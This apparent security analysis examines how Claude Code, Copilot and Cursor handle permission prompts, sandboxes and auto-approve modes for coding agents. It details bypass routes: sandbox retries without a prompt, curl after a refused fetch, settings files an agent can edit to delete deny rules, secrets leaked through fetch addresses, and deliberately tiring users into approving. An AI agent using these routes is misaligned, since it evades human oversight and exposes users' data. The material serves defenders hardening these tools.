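A project can include its own `sandbox.json`. Cursor combines the file's allowed domains with the user's, unless a team administrator has set a list that replaces both. A stranger's project could therefore allow the sandbox to connect to the stranger's server. Copilot CLI doesn't accept sandbox settings from a repository.

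Cursor may ask for approval before running a command even when the sandbox allows the domain. In the forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user asked the agent to run curl with apache.org, which is on the default list, and was surprised to see a prompt. A staff member explained that Cursor decides on approval before the command starts, when the model asks for network access without naming a domain. The domain list filters connections only after that.

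The staff member said the user could avoid the prompt by allowing all network access in the sandbox, which would open every host, or by adding the command to the command allowlist, which would keep the domain filter. The second option is much safer because it removes the prompt for one command without changing what other commands can reach.

### When a command leaves the sandbox

Some commands don't work in a sandbox, so all three products let the agent retry them outside it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the retry normally brings up a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so no prompt appears.

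Rules that allow an interpreter can let the agent bypass the sandbox's network restrictions. Suppose a developer has allowed every Python command and later turns on the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks a Python script from connecting to an unknown host, the agent in Manual mode can rerun the script outside the sandbox without asking, because the old rule covers it. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries.

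Copilot prompts the user to approve a retry. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that an approved command bypasses the sandbox's proxy and can receive real passwords or access tokens instead of the placeholders used inside the sandbox. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, the reviewing model decides whether to allow the retry.

### How a WebFetch rule opens Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code builds the sandbox's list of allowed domains partly from the developer's fetch rules. Suppose a developer has turned on the sandbox, and the agent asks to read a page about pagination on docs.example.com. The developer chooses "don't ask again", which leaves these settings in effect:

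```json
{
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true },
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)"]
  }
}
```

The rule allows later fetches from the site, but it also adds docs.example.com to the sandbox's list of allowed hosts, so shell commands can send data there. If a prompt injection leads the agent to run a command that uploads a configuration file to that host, the proxy allows the connection. Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt in the sandbox's auto-allow mode, so a developer in Manual mode may see no prompt before the upload.

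The form of the rule makes a difference. The table shows what happens in Manual mode with auto-allow on:

| Allow rule | Fetch from docs.example.com | Sandboxed command connects to docs.example.com |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompt | Prompt |
| `WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)` | Runs | Runs |
| `WebFetch(domain:docs.example.*)` | Runs | Prompt |
| `WebFetch(domain:*)` | Runs | Runs |
| `WebFetch` | Runs | Prompt |

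Two of the rules allow every fetch, but only `domain:*` also opens the sandbox to every host. It has done so since version 2.1.186, a little after wildcards began to work for fetches. The third rule has no effect on the sandbox because the sandbox accepts a wildcard only on its own or at the start of a domain.

The harm the extra access can do depends on the host. A documentation site that accepts no uploads will probably reject an uploaded file, though its operator may still log part of the request. A shared host such as github.com is riskier, and Anthropic warns that allowing it in the sandbox can let data leak. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that contain credentials, so the leaked data could come from outside the project.

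The link is convenient because a developer who trusts a site for fetches doesn't have to approve it again for commands. But the option in the fetch prompt names only the domain, and a developer who wants the agent to read documentation has little reason to expect that the option also covers uploads. That broader coverage fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that a rule saved from a prompt covers only what its option named.

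A developer can keep the WebFetch rule for a site but stop sandboxed commands from connecting to it by adding the host to the sandbox's `deniedDomains` list. WebFetch still follows its own rule. For github.com, this would also stop sandboxed commands from downloading or publishing code there.

Approving a host for a shell command can also allow web fetches from it. If a sandboxed command needs a new host, such as registry.npmjs.org, answering "Yes" allows that host for the rest of the session. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval as a WebFetch rule, so the agent can also fetch any page on that host in later sessions without a prompt.

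## Do developers read the permission prompts?

Many developers approve permission prompts without reading them closely. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, only 143 refused it. Nobody appears to have run a similar test with fetch prompts, where the user has to judge a web address instead of a command.

### What an approval rate can show

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts as of March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the share at 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the task plans that Claude Code submits for their approval.

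Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar prompts. But careful users would also approve nearly everything, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A developer who studies each request and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while one who clicks "Yes" without looking approves 100%. Their approval rates are almost the same, even though only the first developer stopped the dangerous requests.

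The comparison with plans doesn't settle whether developers read the prompts either, since a user may reject a safe plan because they'd prefer a different approach. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A plan gives users many more chances to disagree about direction than a request to run the tests does, so someone could read both with equal care and still reject far more plans.

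Between March and August, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Possible explanations include growing fatigue, better models that make fewer bad requests, and a change in who still sees prompts after auto mode became available. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by tool, so the approval rate for fetches could differ from the overall rate.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

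To measure attention, researchers have to show people something they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this in a coding study with professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

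Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full set of results:

| | Reviewing model blocked it | Reviewing model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the model's protection, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed.

They also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits older research on habituation, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the drop may have occurred because the late group contained more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic's article doesn't give the size of each group or explain how the timing of the dangerous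 prompt was chosen.

Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, and a low score for human reviewers supports that decision. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because they had no code or passwords of their own to lose.

Other features of the study should have made the task easier. People tend to try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous, whereas a request caused by a prompt injection may look like part of the job. Even if developers were three times as attentive in their own projects as these testers were, they would still approve about 59% of such commands.

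The article also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so it's hard to tell whether the 143 had read the command or were just more inclined to refuse any prompt.

People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The group blocked 59.6% of those seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

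Each prompt in Yan's study described the action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. That probably helped, but the session was also short and the participants weren't trying to get their own work done. The unwanted actions also differed in that most were things a reasonable person might accept, such as $12 of travel insurance. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling.

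### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
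| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the share who read the prompts carefully may also be lower than the 47.7% who say they do.

The interviews suggest that time pressure, as well as repetition, leads developers to approve prompts without reading them carefully. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline, and someone in that kind of hurry may skip even the first prompt of the day.

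Salerno and colleagues don't report a result for network access, but two of their findings are relevant to it. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A fetch looks read-only because the agent is asking to read a page. A developer may therefore approve it readily, even though the address can carry sensitive data they would refuse to share if asked directly.

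### The closest evidence on fetches

The closest measure of attention to fetch prompts comes from the survey by Wu and colleagues, who asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who said often or very often was highest for access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%).

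Developers say they watch the reading of secrets more closely than the requests that could send them out, which is a poor match for how a leak happens. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading a project's files, so the fetch may be the only step the developer gets to approve, and it is the type of action developers most often approve without careful review.

The 36% figure combines web pages with APIs and connected tools, so the share for fetches alone could be quite different. It also depends on what people remember about their own behavior. Approving a request without close review isn't always a mistake, for example when the agent repeatedly requests the same Python manual page.

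Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to each file line by line, were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands but not internet access. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and a fetch doesn't produce a diff.

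Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make developers careless, but a warning about data theft may not be enough to change how they answer prompts.

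The survey didn't test whether attention falls during a session, which Wu and colleagues list as a hypothesis for future work. Other evidence about fetch prompts consists mostly of individual complaints. For example, *Web lookups now require authorization per site?* complains about having to approve each site in Cursor.

### When reading the prompt isn't enough

Some prompts leave out information a careful reader would need. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of these, the agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described attacks someone had demonstrated or weaknesses nobody had yet exploited.

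The researchers judged that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and a prompt appeared but was uninformative in 31, with six reports involving both.

These problems call for different remedies. The 80 cases show what can happen when nobody reviews an action, and many of those users had presumably switched the prompts off because there were so many. In the 31 cases, reading the prompt more closely might not have helped. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The developer would have to read the file before answering to judge whether the command is safe.

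The counts can't show how common either problem is, because people post about an agent that deleted their files but rarely about a prompt they read and refused. Also, Zhong and colleagues studied damage to files and leaks from them, not web requests as such.

A fetch prompt that shows the full address is more informative in one respect than a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, because the user can see everything that the address will send to the site. Anthropic's documentation on Claude Code permissions pictures only a shell command prompt, so the picture doesn't show how much of the address a fetch prompt includes.

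A prompt can lack even this basic information. In Crush, another coding agent, the path field in the fetch prompt used to show the project's folder instead of the address. The developer hems corrected this in a change titled *fix*.

### Could a careful user spot a secret in an address?

Sometimes. It depends on what the secret looks like and how the address carries it. The table compares four requests, with invented values:

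| What the address contains | What the user sees | Would a careful user notice a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| A random 40-character key | `https://docs.example.com/search?q=EXAMPLE0KEY0...` | Probably |
| A password made of ordinary words | `https://docs.example.com/search?q=quiet+harbor+lantern` | Only if they know the password |
| A link to one version of a file on GitHub | An address with 40 random-looking letters and digits in the path | There is no leak, but it looks like one |
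| No secret, but the request raises a download count that an attacker can read | The ordinary address of a public file | No |

The third row is a problem because it leads developers to ignore the warning sign in the first row. GitHub identifies each saved version of a project with a long string, usually 40 characters, and developers see these strings all the time. After approving a few dozen links that contain them, a developer has good reason to assume that the next long string is harmless too.

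Long addresses are also tedious to check. An address at WebFetch's limit of about 2,000 characters would fill about 25 lines of a terminal 80 characters wide. Few people would read all of it, though the length alone should make them suspicious.

Developers can check the host much more easily than the rest of the address, because it is short and always comes near the start. But a domain rule already checks the host. The prompt's main advantage over a saved rule is that a developer can look at the rest of the address and ask why it's there. If the agent is looking up pagination, the word "pagination" in the query is expected, but a string the developer can't account for needs an explanation. Refusing the request and asking the agent what the string is for takes a few seconds.

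Better prompts could make this easier. Wang and colleagues point to the warnings browsers show when they can't verify a site's identity. Most people ignored the early versions, but many more heeded them after researchers simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. A fetch prompt could highlight any part of the address the model wrote itself, so the user wouldn't have to search for it. That would help with the first two rows of the table, but not with the download count.

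### Why asking more often can make things worse

If people tire of prompts, a tool that asks about everything may let more dangerous actions through than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea.

In the model, a guard gives each action a risk score. The tool runs actions with low scores automatically and asks a person about the rest. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard scores it too low and nobody sees it, or if the person sees it and approves it anyway.

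Turan assumes that the person starts out perfect and stays perfect for a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

```
r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))
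```

With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Now suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spread. The table applies Turan's formula to three invented tools:

| How often the tool asks | Dangerous actions it shows the user | Dangerous actions it runs without asking | Dangerous actions the user approves, on average | Total that get through |
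|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 25 times | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 times | 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The second tool does best, even though it runs two dangerous actions without asking. The third tool shows the user every dangerous action, but it shows most of them when the user is already tired.

The second tool's advantage depends on how well its guard picks out risky actions. If the guard chose its 25 prompts at random, they would include only 2.5 dangerous actions on average, and the other 7.5 would run unseen. That is much worse than asking about everything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly concludes from another simulation of tired reviewers that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The ranking of approaches in that simulation also changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

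Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. With a capacity of 25, asking about 64% of the actions gave the best result, letting 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about all 125 let 57% through. These percentages are high partly because the set is difficult. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, whereas in ordinary work nearly all requests are harmless.

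An attacker could also tire the user on purpose. Turan simulated a malicious action that comes after 50 harmless ones. If the tool asks about 88% of the harmless actions, the simulated user approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it asks about only 26%, the user is still fresh and refuses. With fetches, the attacker could trigger many requests for ordinary documentation pages and then one that carries a secret.

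Turan says that the fatigue curve is an assumption and isn't based on measurements of real people. The evidence from people is mixed. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated. But another group in Yan's study first set rules that reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, and then approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk.

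The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action matters even more. Suppose users catch 17% of dangerous actions in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. In the example above, 8.9 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through with the tool that asks 100 times, and 8.6 with the tool that asks 25 times. Asking less often would spare the developer 75 interruptions but add very little safety.

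## What still stands when prompts are switched off?

An auto-approve mode lets the agent fetch, without asking, from any site that no rule mentions. In Claude Code, a deny rule still blocks the fetch in this mode. In Copilot CLI, whether it does depends on how the developer wrote the rule. Cursor doesn't document whether deny rules still apply.

### What each mode removes

Claude Code's auto-approve mode is `bypassPermissions`. The user has to enable it when starting the program, usually with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, and can't switch to it in a session that started without it. The first time, Claude Code shows a dialog where the user has to accept responsibility for what the agent does. It saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

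A similar flag, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, only makes bypassPermissions mode available to switch on later. But Anthropic says that in a terminal session where the mode is available, plan mode no longer blocks file edits or shell commands. The model still has instructions to plan without editing, but nothing enforces them.

VS Code has three ways to approve everything:

- Allow all approves every tool call in one session.
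- Autopilot does the same, answers the agent's questions automatically, and keeps it working until it decides that the task is complete.
- `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` approves tool calls in every workspace.

VS Code recommends Allow all over the global setting for anyone who doesn't need auto-approval everywhere.

In Copilot CLI, `--yolo` is another name for `--allow-all`, which combines three options that remove tool approval, file path limits and web address checks. Removing the path limits makes a leak worse, because the agent can read keys outside the project. A developer who only wants to stop fetch prompts can use `--allow-all-urls` and keep the other two checks.

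Cursor's Run Everything also drops the sandbox and the reviewing model, and the setting that limits reading outside the project no longer applies. Separate protections can still require approval for browser actions, file deletions and changes outside the workspace, but Cursor lists no such protection for fetches.

### A fetch from a denied domain

Suppose a developer never wants the agent to contact files.example.com, writes a rule against it, and then switches the prompts off. The table shows whether the agent can still fetch from the site:

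| Tool and mode | Rule against files.example.com | Does the fetch run? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | `WebFetch(domain:files.example.com)` in the deny list | No |
| Copilot in VS Code, Allow all | `false` in `chat.tools.urls.autoApprove` | Yes |
| Copilot in VS Code, Allow all | `Domain(files.example.com)` in an administrator's deny list | No |
| Copilot CLI, `--yolo` | `--deny-tool='url(files.example.com)'` | No |
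| Copilot CLI, `--yolo` | `--deny-url=files.example.com`, or an entry in `deniedUrls` | Unclear |
| Cursor editor, Run Everything | None documented | Yes |
| Cursor CLI, Run Everything | `WebFetch(files.example.com)` in the deny list | Unclear |

Claude Code keeps the firmest limits because it checks deny and ask rules before it applies the permission mode. Hooks also still run, and Anthropic says they can block a call even in bypassPermissions mode. Allow rules have no effect in that mode, though, so an agent with five documentation sites on its allow list can still fetch from anywhere.

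Ask rules still apply when prompts are switched off, so a developer can add `WebFetch` to the ask list to keep the prompts for fetches while dropping most of the others.

It is unclear whether Copilot CLI still enforces `--deny-url` rules under `--yolo`. GitHub says that deny rules take precedence even under `--allow-all`, but it says this about `--deny-tool`, and describes `--deny-url` only as taking precedence over `--allow-url`. `--yolo` includes `--allow-all-urls`, which GitHub says disables URL verification. If that verification includes the check for denied addresses, `--yolo` disables that check too. Writing the rule with `--deny-tool` avoids this uncertainty.

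In VS Code, if an administrator's network filter lists permitted domains, Copilot harness sessions can't fetch from any others, "even with Allow all selected", according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. Microsoft confirms that a filter that lists only denied domains covers the built-in browser, but doesn't say whether it covers the Copilot harness's fetch tool, so that needs testing.

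### What the agent can do after a refusal

Even blocking WebFetch outright may not stop data from leaving. When WebFetch fails, the model can try the same address with curl, and in bypassPermissions mode that command runs without a prompt unless a separate rule covers it.

A sandbox can stop the curl request. If the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the WebFetch deny rule also blocks sandboxed commands from reaching files.example.com. But in `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can retry the command outside the sandbox without approval unless the developer has set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`.

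In VS Code, an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands under Allow all and Autopilot. GitHub advises Copilot CLI users to consider a sandbox before choosing any allow-all option. In either product, the sandbox can block a network request only if someone has also restricted the sandbox's network access.

### How common these modes are

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

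The 62% is a poor measure of auto-approval, because it counts someone who once saved a rule for `npm test` the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is clearer, but it counts sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. It also leaves out scripted runs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt and the mode is more tempting.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in a container or on a spare machine, so the figure can't show how often the mode exposed a developer's own files. It also dates from before August, when auto mode became the default on most plans, so the share may have fallen since. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

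### The case for running without prompts

A developer who leaves an agent running a large migration overnight may come back to find it stopped at its second permission prompt. An auto-approve mode prevents that. On a disposable machine, such as a temporary container, a destructive command also does limited damage because it can only ruin a copy.

Some models have also become hard to hijack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. With Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the three Claude models named in the article, it comes to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable Full Access mode, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time, or in 137 of 720 attempts.

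So the same kind of setting can be much riskier with one model than with another. The low figure for Claude may understate the risk, because the attacks were tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned to a current model might do better. The test also covered only deliberate attacks, not accidental leaks.

Vendors attach conditions to these modes:

- Anthropic says to use bypassPermissions only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also refuses to start in this mode as root, the account that can change anything on the machine, unless it recognizes a sandbox.
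- GitHub strongly recommends an isolated environment for `--yolo`. It also warns against an alias that applies the option every time the program starts. Setting the environment variable `COPILOT_ALLOW_ALL` in a shell profile would have the same effect as such an alias.
- VS Code says to use Allow all and Autopilot only in a trusted workspace, and shows a warning the first time someone selects either.

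The part of Anthropic's condition that matters for leaks is "without internet access". Deleting a container protects the developer's machine, but it doesn't bring back code the agent has already sent elsewhere. An agent that needs to read web pages can't fully meet this condition. The nearest substitute is a container that can reach only a few hosts and holds no important passwords.

Unattended work doesn't strictly require bypassPermissions, because dontAsk mode never waits for an answer. However, someone has to list the permitted actions in advance, and a missing entry can make the task fail. Another option is to let a reviewing model decide which actions to allow.

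### Settings that the agent can change

Approval settings are usually stored in a file. If the agent can edit that file, a prompt injection can make it turn off the prompts and then take actions that the user would otherwise have had to approve. A settings file that comes with a repository has a similar weakness, because its author has already decided for the user which actions need approval.

In 2025, VS Code saved an agent's changes to disk before asking users to keep or undo them, according to GitHub. A change to a settings file could therefore take effect before anyone reviewed it. Security researchers, including Johann Rehberger, reported that an agent could turn on auto-approval in a project's own settings this way.

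VS Code's developers then stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace and added a confirmation prompt for sensitive files, such as configuration files. However, "Allow all" skips confirmation for file edits, presumably including edits to these files.

Claude Code has a list of protected paths, including its own `.claude` folder, git's configuration and shell startup files. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to them in advance, but in bypassPermissions mode the agent can write to all of them without a prompt.

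This weakens the "No" for Claude Code in the table above. The deny rule still applies when prompts are switched off, but the file that contains it is no longer protected. A hijacked agent could delete the rule against files.example.com and then contact the site, by the next session at the latest.

A developer can reduce this risk with `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse to change settings files in every mode, though a script the agent runs might still change them. Managed settings are stronger because user and project settings can't override an administrator's rules. This protection still depends on the agent's account being unable to edit the administrator's files.

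The tools also limit what a downloaded project can switch on:

- Claude Code ignores bypassPermissions as a starting mode in either of the project's settings files and starts in Manual mode instead. Its cloud sessions ignore that starting mode in any settings file.
- Copilot CLI reads only a few keys from a repository's settings, none of which grants permissions.
- Cursor has a protection for the `.cursor` folder, and Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* advises teams to keep it on. Its sandbox also guards sensitive configuration files against shell commands, but Run Everything doesn't use the sandbox.

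### How an organization can forbid these modes

Administrators can block auto-approval in all of these tools, though not on every plan:

| Tool | What the administrator sets | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"` in Claude Code's managed settings | bypassPermissions |
| Copilot CLI, VS Code and the Copilot app | The same key and value in GitHub's enterprise-managed settings | `--yolo` and the separate allow-all options, Allow all and global auto-approval in VS Code, "Approve all" in the app |
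| VS Code | The `ChatToolsAutoApprove` policy to `false` | Global auto-approval |
| Cursor | The organization's Run Mode policy to Auto-review | Run Everything |

The Claude Code setting works from any settings file, so developers can also use it to block their own access to the mode. If they set it in their own file, they can remove it at any time.

GitHub introduced its lock on June 17, 2026, for organizations with Copilot Business or Enterprise (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). GitHub (2026) extended it to the Copilot app in July, but it doesn't apply to the cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the strictest value applies if several policy layers set the key, and Copilot CLI treats an unrecognized value as "disable", so a typo can't leave the mode available.

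The lock doesn't affect assisted permissions, where a model approves calls. Administrators have a separate setting for those.

When the `ChatToolsAutoApprove` policy is `false`, VS Code ignores the tool approvals that developers saved earlier and offers only one-time approval. Developers can't undo this in their own settings, because a policy value overrides both user and workspace settings, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*. This keeps overly broad approvals from taking effect, but the extra prompts may add to approval fatigue.

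VS Code disables the Claude and Codex harnesses by default wherever Copilot's managed settings apply, because the harnesses can't enforce those settings. Since version 1.147, an administrator can allow them again, but their sessions then run without Copilot's permission and sandbox controls. An organization that does this has to restrict those agents separately.

Cursor's table of plans lists control over automatic running as an Enterprise feature. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, William_MacDonald asked how to make everyone on a team vet commands before they run. The reply was that each developer could choose this in their own settings, but the Teams plan had no way to enforce it centrally.

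With Copilot, an administrator can also leave the modes available but protect particular sites. A managed ask rule such as `Domain(api.github.com)` requires a person to approve each request to that host, and GitHub says neither bypass mode nor a saved approval can satisfy it. For shell commands, the administrator can make the sandbox mandatory by setting `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable` to `true` and `allowBypass` to `false`. The agent then stops working if the sandbox can't start, and users can't approve commands to run outside it.

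## Can a model review requests better than the user?

A model probably reviews requests better than a developer who approves prompts by habit. Anthropic calls its own reviewing model "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every request carefully. None of the tests below gives a separate result for web fetches.

That version is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on August 14, 2026, and later extended it to everyone else.

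### What the reviewing model sees

Suppose a developer asks for pagination, and the agent tries to fetch `https://docs.example.com/search?q=pagination`. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model receives the user's messages, the instructions in CLAUDE.md, and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups such as opening a file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. By default, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5.

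Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the reviewer, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It leaves out tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. If a bug report contains an instruction to upload a password file, the reviewer never receives the report, but it can see that the user didn't ask for the upload. When Anthropic showed the reviewer everything, the reviewer caught fewer overreaching actions. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

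Under this design, the reviewer doesn't receive the files the agent read, so it can't check whether a string in a fetch address is a key from one of them. It has to judge from the task and what the string looks like, so it may miss a password made of ordinary words that the developer would recognize.

This description covers the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the review, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the server receives more information. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

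### Two stages, and what they miss

The reviewer, which is instructed to block if in doubt, first gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.

Anthropic tested both stages in March 2026, when the reviewer was the older Sonnet 4.6:

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
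|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real calls by its employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in 10,000 calls, but it also approves about 39 of the 1,000 leaks that the first stage had stopped. Developers who worry mainly about leaks might prefer the first stage alone, though it would block one harmless call in twelve.

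The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The reviewer missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

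The invented leaks are closer to the problem with fetches, because some had credentials in web addresses. Others were uploads or pushes to untrusted repositories, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for leaks through web addresses.

### How a fetch passes through auto mode

Claude Code checks the developer's rules before it consults the reviewer. The table shows what happens to two fetches from docs.example.com, one harmless and one carrying the invented key from earlier:

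| Saved rule for the host | `/search?q=pagination` | `/search?q=EXAMPLE0KEY0...` |
|---|---|---|
| None | The reviewer should allow it | The reviewer should block it |
| Allow | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| Ask | Prompt | Prompt |
| Deny | Blocked | Blocked |

In the first row, two of the reviewer's default instructions apply. One allows read-only web requests, and the other forbids sending sensitive data outside. The ban takes precedence, so the result depends on whether the model recognizes the string as a secret.

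In the second row, the reviewer never sees the address because domain rules still apply in auto mode. Auto mode does set aside rules that allow every shell command, every Python command, a package manager's run commands or the launch of helper agents.

Developers can also send the remaining shell commands to the reviewer by setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to `true`. Anthropic documents no such setting for fetches, but a developer can have fetches from a site reviewed by deleting its allow rule in `/permissions`. In auto mode, this adds little work for the developer because the reviewer approves or denies the requests.

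Claude Code is stricter with sandboxed shell commands. If a command requests access to particular hosts, the reviewer checks it even when an allow rule matches, because Anthropic reasons that the rule approves the command but not the hosts. The same reasoning would support reviewing fetches from allowed domains, since a domain rule approves the host but not the query string.

It's unclear whether the reviewer checks fetches from Claude Code's built-in documentation sites. Anthropic describes that list only for Manual and acceptEdits modes.

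A developer can also describe trusted sites to the reviewer in plain English:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": [
      "$defaults",
      "Trusted internal domains: wiki.internal.example.com"
    ]
  }
}
```

Fetches from the wiki still go to the reviewer, but by default the reviewer allows the agent to send data to trusted domains. This suits a company's own servers. A public documentation site doesn't belong on the list of trusted domains, however reputable it is, because the agent has no reason to send it private data.

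The `/auto-mode-setup` command can draft these entries, partly from hosts in commands the agent ran recently. The developer has to accept or discard the whole draft, so it's worth checking the hosts and removing any that shouldn't receive company data.

### What the reviewer should never approve

The reviewer has soft and hard blocking rules. A soft rule covers risky actions such as overwriting a repository's history, and the user can override it by asking for that exact action. A hard rule applies even if the user asks for the action. The built-in hard rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

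This hard rule is still an instruction to a model, which has to recognize a leak before it can block it. Developers can also remove the rule by accident, because a custom `hard_deny` list replaces the built-in one unless it includes `"$defaults"`.

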